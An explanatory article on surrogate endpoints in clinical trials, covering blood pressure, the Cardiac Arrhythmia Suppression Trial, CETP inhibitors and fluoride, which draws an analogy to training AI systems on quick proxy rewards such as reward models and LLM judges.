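# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, and what they teach about training AI on fast proxies of slow outcomes

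## What a surrogate endpoint is, and why fast measures are used

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of an outcome patients care about, usually because the measure is quicker to obtain. A trial of a blood pressure drug can record blood pressure within weeks, whereas counting the strokes the drug prevents takes years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate, according to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Some surrogates have worked well for decades, but others have been badly misleading, and a few drugs that improved the surrogate turned out to kill patients. Developers of AI systems make a similar substitution when they train on quick ratings and automatic scores, so medicine's experience with surrogates is relevant to AI training.

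### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. Examples include stroke, a broken hip, pain and death. A biomarker is a characteristic that doctors measure as an indicator of a normal process in the body, a disease process or a response to treatment, such as a blood test result, a scan or a blood pressure reading. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), the vocabulary that FDA shares with the US National Institutes of Health, a biomarker is never a measure of how someone feels, functions or survives. An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that a trial analyses. A surrogate endpoint replaces a clinical outcome that investigators expect it to predict. Most biomarkers are never used as surrogate endpoints. Doctors use them for other purposes, such as diagnosing a disease or adjusting a dose.

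The standard example of a surrogate endpoint is blood pressure, which stands in for stroke. The statistician Susan Ellenberg pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993) that lowering raised blood pressure does not in itself improve physical functioning or quality of life, and is valuable only because it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Bone mineral density, measured by an X-ray scan, stands in for fractures. In cancer trials, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) stand in for overall survival (the time until death from any cause).

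### How a trial measures an effect

In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign patients to receive the new treatment or to join a comparison group. The two groups differ at the start only by chance, so investigators can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. The comparison group often receives a placebo, an inert copy of the drug, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the real drug.

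Relative risk is the share of treated patients who have the event divided by the share in the comparison group. If 3 in 100 treated patients have the event against 4 in 100 in the comparison group, the relative risk is 0.75, a reduction of a quarter. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur over time among people who have not yet had one, so it reflects when events happen as well as how many. For harmful events, a value below 1 on either measure favours the treatment. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data; if investigators repeated a trial many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect.

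Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled the records of 344,716 people from 48 randomised trials. Among participants with no earlier cardiovascular disease, each fall of 5 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.91 for a major event such as a stroke or heart attack. The 95% confidence interval, 0.89 to 0.94, lies wholly below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the benefit. The interval is narrow because 42,324 people across the 48 trials had such an event, a number few single trials approach.

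### Why trials use surrogates

The same data illustrate what a surrogate saves. The median follow-up was about four years, and 4.0% of all participants had a stroke. Adler and colleagues found that the risk of stroke dropped by 13% for each 5 mm Hg fall in blood pressure. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mm Hg and the risk of stroke by 13%, and its maker wants a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. These two conventions contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, to the calculation of how many patients the trial needs.

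For blood pressure, the number per group depends on the spread of readings between patients (a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg in these trials) relative to the difference the trial has to detect:

2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 250 people per group

For stroke, it depends on the two risks, here 4.0% without the drug and 3.48% with it:

7.84 × (0.040 × 0.960 + 0.0348 × 0.9652) ÷ (0.040 − 0.0348)² ≈ 21,000 people per group

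That is about 500 people in total, compared with 42,000 who have to stay in the trial for four years. The inputs are rough (for example, the 4.0% mixes treated and untreated patients), but no sensible correction would close an eighty-fold gap. Real trials of blood pressure are often smaller still. *Effects of Bushen-Jiangya granules on blood pressure and pharmacogenomic evaluation*, the protocol for a trial of a Chinese herbal preparation, specifies 104 patients per group to detect a fall of 4.5 mm Hg, assuming a narrower spread between patients.

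The gap arises because every patient supplies a blood pressure reading, while nearly all the information about strokes comes from the people who have one. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource*, the handbook that includes the FDA-NIH glossary, states that the power of a trial that waits for events depends on the size of the effect and the number of events, and that having many healthy participants adds little. About 40,000 of the 42,000 people in the imaginary trial would finish it without a stroke. Investigators can get more events from the same enrolment by recruiting people at high risk. Otherwise they must enrol more people or wait longer.

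Osteoporosis researchers have faced this problem for decades. Trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants over three to five years and cost more than $500 million, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an account by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of the effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint. The think tank cites an estimate that a trial measuring bone density instead would need 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. The duration looks optimistic, since the measure that FDA (2025) accepted for postmenopausal women is the change in hip bone density after 24 months. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* forecasts a trial of a few hundred people for two years, which fits that requirement better and is still much smaller and shorter than a trial that counts fractures.

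The wait for results can rule out trials of drugs meant to prevent disease in healthy people. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* summarises an October 2025 meeting where participants thought that showing a clinical benefit might take decades of follow-up, during which the company would pay for the trial and earn nothing from the drug.

Waiting for the clinical outcome can also make a trial's result less clear. Ellenberg gave the example of cancers whose patients often die of something else. Those deaths dilute any difference between the groups, and an earlier endpoint may measure the drug's effect on the disease more precisely. Patients whose cancer returns also move on to other treatments, which makes survival harder to compare. Long placebo trials raise an ethical problem too, once an effective drug exists. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after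 FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, notes this concern for people at high risk of fracture who would be left on placebo for years.

Companies also have a financial reason to want shorter trials, because they file patents early and each year of trials is a year less of exclusive sales. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a 2015 economic study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers drew 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours. Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in many other ways, though the study did tie the investment gap to the length of trials. If it is even partly right, some drugs go untried for lack of a usable surrogate, which harms patients too. Ellenberg noted that people who are ill now may miss out on a better treatment while a survival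 trial runs. She weighed this against the risk of adopting drugs because of early results that never lead to a benefit.

### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of a treatment

The size of that second risk depends on what the marker predicts. Many biomarkers identify people who are likely to do badly, and the FDA-NIH handbook calls these "prognostic biomarkers". Examples are tumour size in cancer and high cholesterol in people who have already had a heart attack. A surrogate has to meet a stricter requirement, which is that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome.

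A marker can predict an outcome even if changing the marker would not change the outcome. Grey hair predicts death within ten years rather well, but we don't expect dyeing it to prolong life. The medical cases are less obvious because the marker usually has some plausible connection with the disease. But the marker and the outcome may go together only because both reflect how ill the patient is, and then a drug that changes only the marker leaves the patient just as ill. The drug may also have other effects on the body that don't show up in the marker.

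Statisticians distinguish two associations between a surrogate and an outcome. The individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients. It can be estimated from a single group of patients, who need not be in a trial. The trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Estimating it requires randomised trials, generally several, that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

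In people with HIV, the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, was a well-documented predictor of how a patient would fare. But Ellenberg reported that changes in the count did not track disease progression and survival closely enough to be used to judge drugs. In a large placebo-controlled trial in people without symptoms, zidovudine, an early HIV drug, affected CD4 counts but not disease progression or mortality. The weak relation may be partly due to noise in CD4 measurements. The FDA now accepts the amount of virus in the blood as the surrogate for HIV drugs.

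Tumour shrinkage raises the same difficulty. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours do not, and DeMets, Psaty and Fleming observe in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that many people take this alone as proof of a valid surrogate. But patients are not randomly assigned to have their tumours shrink. Those who responded may have had milder disease or stronger constitutions, and might have outlived the others on any treatment. DeMets and colleagues therefore repeat an earlier paper's warning that a correlate is not necessarily a surrogate. They cite an analysis by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that remove a restraint on the immune system. Across those trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was 0.57, where 1 would be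 perfect agreement. The confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.89, so the true relation could be anything from weak to strong. In the most notorious case of a misleading surrogate, drugs given after a heart attack suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death, but raised mortality.

Blood pressure is supported by the kind of evidence that these markers lacked. Adler and colleagues found that trials in which treatment lowered blood pressure more also prevented proportionately more cardiovascular events. Using blood pressure as a surrogate is justified by this relation, not by the fact that people with high blood pressure have more strokes.

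In the FDA-NIH handbook, a "predictive biomarker" identifies the people who will respond to a particular treatment, as mutations in the BRCA genes do for certain ovarian cancer drugs. It helps a doctor choose which patients to treat. The name makes it easy to confuse with a surrogate endpoint, but it can't replace finding out whether those patients benefited.

### "Validated" and "reasonably likely"

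US law recognises two grades of surrogate. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes the statute, under which a surrogate is either "known to predict clinical benefit" or "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". FDA calls surrogates in the first group "validated". The think tank's account traces the distinction to Robert Temple, an FDA official, in the 1980s.

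A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval without a further study showing that patients benefit. In *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks for a clear account of the mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Observational studies can add support but are generally not enough on their own. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate, and so is LDL cholesterol for cardiovascular events. The working group allows exceptions where the marker lies directly in the disease pathway or is the disease itself. For instance, FDA accepts the absence of hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment based on observational studies, because doctors regard that result as a cure of the infection.

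A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale in biology or in population studies, but too little trial evidence for the higher grade. It can support accelerated approval, a route that the United States created in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that patients benefit. FDA's table lists reduction of amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as a reasonably likely surrogate. It lists tumour shrinkage under both accelerated and traditional approval, depending on the cancer, the size and duration of the effect, and the other treatments available. FDA calls a surrogate a "candidate" while its ability to predict benefit is still under evaluation.

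FDA decides a marker's grade case by case, according to the disease, the patients, the way the drug works and the treatments that already exist. For example, its table lists bone density as a surrogate for men with osteoporosis, but only for drugs already shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Participants in the Duke meeting found it unclear how a surrogate moves from the lower grade to the higher. They complained that progression-free survival is widely used despite its weak relation to overall survival, while a kidney measure with much stronger evidence is accepted only in select settings.

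### Fast signals in AI training

AI developers face a similar mismatch of timescales. Someone who builds a tutoring chatbot wants students to learn, which may show only in an exam months later, and other effects, such as growing dependence on the system, may take years to appear. Training adjusts a system over a very large number of outputs and needs a score for each, often within seconds. The developer therefore chooses a proxy reward, a measurable score that training raises in place of what the developer actually wants. For computer code, the score may record whether a program passes its tests. For conversation, it often comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as scores for answers that no person has read. The developer may instead use an LLM judge, a language model that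 grades another model's outputs according to written instructions. Developers also decide which version to release largely on quick evidence, such as test scores and a few days of users' reactions. Students who get highly rated answers may well learn more than students who get poorly rated ones, but this doesn't show that students will learn more after training has pushed the ratings up, and CD4 counts failed as a surrogate in the same way.

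## The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats prevents sudden death in people who have had a heart attack. American doctors were already prescribing two of the trial's three drugs, encainide and flecainide, to about 200,000 people. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

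### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

Many survivors of a heart attack have extra beats, which start in the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) before the next normal beat is due. Patients often don't notice them. But DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with frequent extra beats had about four times the mortality of other survivors. Many of those with frequent extra beats died suddenly from ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood.

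Cardiologists had investigated whether extra beats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart. As Maloney explained in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), extra beats predicted death independently of the ejection fraction, a standard measure of damage that gives the share of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism, since an extra beat at the wrong moment can set off fibrillation.

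The drugs clearly reduced the marker, extra heartbeats. Encainide's maker, Bristol-Myers, told FDA's advisers that two weeks of treatment cut extra beats by a median of 69% on a lower dose and 86% on a higher one, while patients on placebo had 11% more. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported these figures in *BMs Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The cardiologist Mike Lauer later explained the reasoning of the time in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018): extra beats mean a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs remove them, so the drugs should reduce the risk.

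FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986. The labels covered life-threatening arrhythmias and milder ones that caused symptoms. They did not cover heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused no symptoms, but many doctors treated such patients anyway. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reports that pharmacies received 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988. The companies encouraged such treatment. Maloney complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known ability to cause arrhythmias. Pink Sheet also reported that documents released by a congressional subcommittee in 1991 showed that Bristol-Myers had promoted encainide for mild arrhythmias while FDA was trying to get the promotional material changed.

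Lauer recalls that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical, because half the patients would go without drugs the doctors were sure worked. That argument assumed what the trial was meant to test. DeMets and Friedman point out that earlier trials had not shown that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced deaths after a heart attack. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the part of NIH that funds heart research, decided to run the trial.

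### Who entered the trial

The NHLBI first funded a pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed extra beats, and the study found no major toxicity, but it was far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

CAST started enrolling in June 1987. Doctors fitted each candidate with a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours and looked for six or more extra beats an hour. They sought patients with few or no symptoms and a somewhat reduced ejection fraction.

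Each eligible patient then went through an open-label run-in, in which doctors and patients knew which drug they were using. Patients tried one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until one worked well enough. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the NHLBI's description of the trial, defines this as removing at least 80% of the extra beats and at least 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. Patients who couldn't tolerate the drugs, or whose arrhythmias got worse, left the study.

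The investigators randomised patients only after the run-in. A patient who had responded to flecainide, for example, received either flecainide or a matching placebo. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and the investigators had randomised 1,727 of them, or 75%. Of these, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo. The other 272 were in the moricizine comparison, which was smaller because moricizine suppressed extra beats in fewer patients.

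The drugs had therefore already suppressed extra beats in every randomised patient. If suppressing them saved lives, it should have done so in this group, and nobody could blame a bad result on patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had failed to control. The run-in also removed patients whom the drugs were visibly harming. But everyone in the run-in took an active drug. DeMets and Friedman write that the death rate during those first weeks seemed higher than expected, but the investigators had no placebo group to compare it with.

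### How the statistical plan dealt with harm

The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients. They assumed that 11% of patients on placebo would die suddenly within three years, and they wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in that rate. They chose a one-tailed test for benefit at the 5% level, which can establish that a drug helps but has no threshold for declaring it harmful. According to DeMets and Friedman, the investigators reasoned that the trial was not meant to demonstrate harm, and that its safety board would probably stop it before the evidence was strong enough to do so.

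The safety board, an independent committee that reviews results while a trial is running, wasn't satisfied with this. At its first meeting, in March 1987, it voted to halve the allowance to 2.5%, so that the drugs would need evidence as strong as in an ordinary two-sided test. It also recommended a matching boundary for harm, a difference large enough that it would consider stopping the trial. The board called this boundary advisory because it wanted to remain free to use its own judgment. The plan therefore provided for harm by the time the first patient enrolled, but only because the board had insisted.

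The board first saw data on deaths in September 1988, when the trial had randomised 1,147 patients. The tables labelled the two groups only as Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among the 576 people in group X and 19 among the 571 in group Y. The members chose not to find out which group was which. Only 22 deaths had occurred, about 5% of the number expected over the whole trial, and they decided to look again in six months.

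Drug Y was the active treatment, and the difference had already crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics were slow to report deaths, and the complete count for that date, 22 against 10, would not have crossed the boundary. Early differences can also reverse. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe a trial of atenolol, a beta blocker, in which an early excess of deaths on the drug became a 15% reduction once 16,000 patients had been followed up. The board's caution was defensible, although more patients died while it waited.

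By late January 1989 the staff compiling the data had seen the gap between the groups widen, and they alerted the NHLBI. On March 2 the board learned which group was which. It asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. These checks confirmed the findings, and at its April 16–17 meeting the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said he was "truly stunned and shocked", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

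### The results for encainide and flecainide

The investigators published the results twice, and later accounts often mix up the two sets of numbers.

Their *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 725 on placebo, followed for an average of ten months. Thirty-three patients on the drugs (4.5%) died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 (1.2%) on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). The report gives total mortality as 56 patients (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). Bigger told reporters that these patients had died or had non-fatal cardiac arrests, so the totals probably include a few people who survived.

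The final report, published in 1991, includes late-arriving data and covers 755 patients on the drugs and 743 on placebo. It counts 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo who died or had a cardiac arrest and were resuscitated. Many summaries, including the one in NEJM Journal Watch, describe all 89 as deaths, but the report's table of causes, which DeMets and Friedman reproduce, shows that eight of them were resuscitated.

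| Cause | Drug: died | Drug: resuscitated | Placebo: died | Placebo: resuscitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 38 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Other heart disease | 15 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 7 | 25 | 1 |

In the trial, 7.4% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.4% of those on placebo. That is a difference of 4.1 percentage points, or one extra death for every 25 people treated for about ten months (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 56 people). With resuscitated patients included, the rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 people treated. Trials stopped early because of an extreme result tend to overstate the effect somewhat, but even one extra death for every 56 people would be a terrible result for a drug given to people who mostly felt well.

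Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. There were no extra deaths from causes unrelated to the heart.

The evidence was weaker for flecainide than for encainide. According to flecainide's boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), as reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, 16 of 315 patients on flecainide died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 309 on the matching placebo. The relative risk is 2.2, but the 95% confidence interval works out at about 0.9 to 5.4. On these early figures, the case against flecainide rested partly on its similarity to encainide.

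### Moricizine and CAST-II

When the board stopped the other two drugs, the few results for moricizine slightly favoured it. Moricizine also acted somewhat differently on the heart, so the investigators continued testing it alone in a trial called CAST-II. They looked for patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the changes, including enrolling people within 90 days of their heart attack, requiring a lower ejection fraction and allowing a higher dose.

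The investigators also changed the run-in. They randomly assigned patients to moricizine or to a comparison group without it for the first two weeks, so that they could measure the risk of starting the drug. In April 1991 the board saw 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 in the comparison group. It voted to continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the board stopped the trial.

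In the final count, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 without it. That is one extra event for every 48 people treated. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clear excess therefore came in the first two weeks, when the original trial had no comparison group. If encainide and flecainide also killed people in their first weeks of treatment, the main results of CAST do not include those deaths.

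### How the drugs may have killed

All three drugs block the channels through which sodium enters heart muscle cells. The inflow of sodium starts the electrical signal that makes each cell contract. Blocking it makes the muscle less excitable, which suppresses stray beats, but it also slows the signal's spread through the heart. The signal already travels slowly in muscle that is scarred or short of blood. If a drug slows it further, the signal can circle back into muscle that has just recovered from the previous beat and set it off again, which can turn into fibrillation. The drugs could therefore improve the marker by removing harmless beats and still make a fatal rhythm more likely.

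Experiments in dogs support this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, compares dogs whose hearts were acutely short of blood with dogs recovering from an earlier heart attack. Flecainide caused arrhythmias, usually fibrillation, in the first group at concentrations within the range doctors aim for in patients, about a twentieth of those needed in the second group. So a patient might do well on the drug for months, until a coronary artery narrowed or became blocked again.

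New arrhythmias may not fully explain the extra deaths, because these drugs also weaken the heart's contraction. In CAST, 11 patients on encainide or flecainide died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so the drugs may have made a new heart attack harder to survive. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect*, a computer simulation of damaged heart muscle, describes the relative importance of weaker pumping and new arrhythmias as still controversial.

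### Why doctors had not noticed

A cardiologist with 50 patients like those in CAST could not have detected the drugs' harm from experience. If 11% of untreated patients died suddenly over three years, as the planners assumed, one or two of the 50 would die within ten months. On encainide or flecainide, about three would die or have a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia. Each death would look like a failure to control the disease, because the patient died of the problem the doctor was treating and the heart monitor had shown the treatment working.

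There were few other warning signs. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. Doctors knew that antiarrhythmic drugs could cause arrhythmias, but they believed the danger came soon after treatment started. Pink Sheet's *FDA Cardio-Renal Advisory Committee Will Review CAST Study* reports that Jeremy Ruskin, a member of the safety board, pointed out in an editorial that the CAST deaths had continued throughout the ten months. Doctors who watched patients closely only for the first few days would have missed most of these deaths.

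Comparing treated patients with past records would not have solved the problem either. Patients on placebo in CAST did better than the planners had assumed, so the board cut the expected number of sudden deaths from 425 to 300. The drugs would have looked less dangerous than they were if patients taking them had been compared with the original assumption. Comparing treated and untreated patients outside a trial has a different flaw, because doctors choose whom to treat and may choose the sicker patients.

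### What changed afterwards

The NHLBI announced the results on April 25, 1989, and the FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias. Many doctors were angry to hear the news first from journalists or frightened patients. Maloney reported that the government defended this by saying that informing doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths. That year, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal criterion for judging surrogates.

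Sales of encainide and flecainide fell by 75%, according to *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997). Sales of the wider class of sodium-channel blockers, most of them older drugs that no comparable trial had tested, fell by only 12% in the following year. But in October 1989 Robert Temple told the FDA's advisers that the agency would not approve two similar, newer drugs for milder arrhythmias, because the data could not rule out a result like that of CAST, Pink Sheet reported. Bristol-Myers withdrew encainide in 1991.

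No one knows how many patients the drugs killed outside the trial. In his book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore alleged a toll comparable to the losses in a war. If all 200,000 users had run the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have killed about 8,000 of them in ten months. But many users had other heart conditions, and their risk may have been quite different.

Anderson and colleagues tested the claim against national death rates. If the drugs had killed 6,000 to 25,000 Americans a year, deaths from coronary disease should have risen above their long-term trend as sales of the drugs grew. They found no such rise. The rate fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, and they concluded that the data ruled out a toll in that range. This is good evidence against the largest estimates, but a smaller toll could go undetected in national figures. Total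 sales of the class also did not grow, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would have left the death rate unchanged.

Doctors gradually turned to other ways of preventing sudden death. Trials had already found that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack, and Maloney noted that this benefit seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Many high-risk patients now receive an implantable defibrillator, which detects a fatal rhythm and stops it with a shock. Lauer notes that trials have shown these devices save lives.

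Flecainide is still used, mainly for arrhythmias that start above the ventricles in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Some cardiologists think the restrictions on it go too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that guidelines applied a finding about heart attack survivors too broadly, extending it to thickened heart muscle and other conditions that CAST never studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that only 19% of the trial's patients had had a narrowed artery reopened with a catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so poor blood supply to the heart muscle may have been more common among them than among similar patients today. The risk may therefore differ in other patients, but it would take new trials to show that flecainide is safe for them.

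## How a drug can improve a marker and harm the patient

Encainide and flecainide are the best known of many drugs that improved a marker and harmed patients. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) collected failures from heart disease, cancer, HIV and osteoporosis and described a few chains of cause and effect that could explain them. The marker may be only a sign of the disease. The disease may harm patients in ways the drug doesn't affect. Or the drug may have effects that don't act through the marker. They thought this last explanation was usually the most plausible. They admitted that matching a failure to a chain was speculation, because nobody fully understands how these diseases and drugs work, and most of their cases fit more than one chain.

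### A marker that is only a sign of the disease

In the simplest chain, the disease changes the marker and harms the patient by separate processes, so correcting the marker doesn't help.

HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, may be a marker of this kind. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs that raise it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial, published in 2012, nearly 16,000 people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina took either dalcetrapib, one of these drugs, or a placebo. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and hardly changed LDL cholesterol, so the trial came close to testing the effect of raising HDL alone. The drug made no detectable difference to the risk of a major cardiovascular event (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16).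 People with low HDL are also more likely to smoke, be overweight and have diabetes, which may explain their higher risk of heart attacks. Raising HDL by some other method could still prevent heart attacks, but this trial gives no reason to expect it.

Cancer prevention trials have a similar problem. In the 1990s, investigators testing whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer counted cancers found by biopsy, because a trial that counted symptoms or deaths might have needed more than 50,000 men. Fleming and DeMets pointed out that about 30% of men over 50 have a small prostate cancer, while only 9% ever develop symptoms and fewer than 3% die of it. A drug could therefore prevent many cancers that would never have caused symptoms. When the trial ended, men on finasteride had about a quarter fewer cancers than men on placebo, but after 15 years overall survival was the same in both groups.

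### Paths that the drug leaves alone

A disease may kill through several causal paths, and a marker may be on only one of them. A drug that blocks only that path will help the patient less than the improvement in the marker suggests, or not at all.

Chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer is a possible example. Adding leucovorin, a relative of the vitamin folic acid, to the drug fluorouracil makes more tumours shrink. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients in which tumours responded in 23% of those on the combination and 11% of those on fluorouracil alone. Survival was almost identical, with a relative risk of 0.97. A tumour counted as responding if it lost half its volume, so most "responders" still had plenty of cancer left to spread or grow back. They also suspected that the treatment's toxicity, which tumour size does not reflect, shortened some lives. An update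 in 2004, with about 3,300 patients, found that the combination extended survival by roughly a month. Tumour shrinkage had therefore correctly indicated a benefit, but doubling the response rate lengthened survival very little.

### Effects that bypass the marker

A drug that acts on the marker nearly always has other effects too. If one of them is harmful enough, it cancels or outweighs any good the drug does through the marker.

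Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors prescribed it widely for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it for that use. Riggs and colleagues then ran a four-year placebo-controlled trial in 202 postmenopausal women who already had spinal fractures. Fleming and DeMets report that fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The spinal difference could be due to chance, but the threefold difference in other fractures is much harder to explain that way (P = 0.01). The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains and can't detect the new bone's poor quality.

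Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large trial. ILLUMINATE enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom took a statin, and randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. LDL is a validated surrogate, so the drug had improved a trusted marker as well as a doubtful one. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because too many patients on the drug were dying. In the end, 93 patients died with torcetrapib and 59 without it, a hazard ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), and major cardiovascular events rose by a quarter.

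Dalcetrapib raised HDL without causing such harm, so the extra deaths probably came from something peculiar to torcetrapib. The drug raised blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg, which may have contributed but doesn't explain the result alone. Adler and colleagues' pooled trials suggest that a rise of that size increases major cardiovascular events by about 10%, and the fall in LDL should have offset some of that. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (2025) compared blood proteins before and after treatment in ILLUMINATE and combined the results with human genetic data. It identified 17 proteins that torcetrapib altered and that may have helped cause the harm. Many more protein changes seemed to be consequences of the drug's unintended effects. Two decades later, even with stored blood from a huge trial, researchers have identified possible causes but haven't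 settled on an explanation.

Effects that bypass the marker can also cancel a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as expected from the lower cholesterol, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Doctors could not have known from a cholesterol reading which of these treatments to use.

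Some drugs even make patients feel better while shortening their lives. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, makes the heart pump harder, and patients who took it could exercise more. In a large trial, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo. Being able to exercise more is itself a clinical outcome, so a patient might reasonably accept some risk in exchange, but can only make that choice if someone has measured the risk.

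Concluding that a drug has a bypassing effect takes evidence, not just the possibility of one. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that calcium channel blockers might do harm that offset their benefit to blood pressure, and cited an observational study that linked these drugs to heart attacks. Blood pressure turned out to be a better guide than the critics feared. In 2002 ALLHAT, a trial with more than 33,000 participants, found that the calcium channel blocker amlodipine prevented heart attacks about as well as a diuretic did, although more patients on amlodipine developed heart failure.

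### Longer progression-free survival and doubtful overall survival

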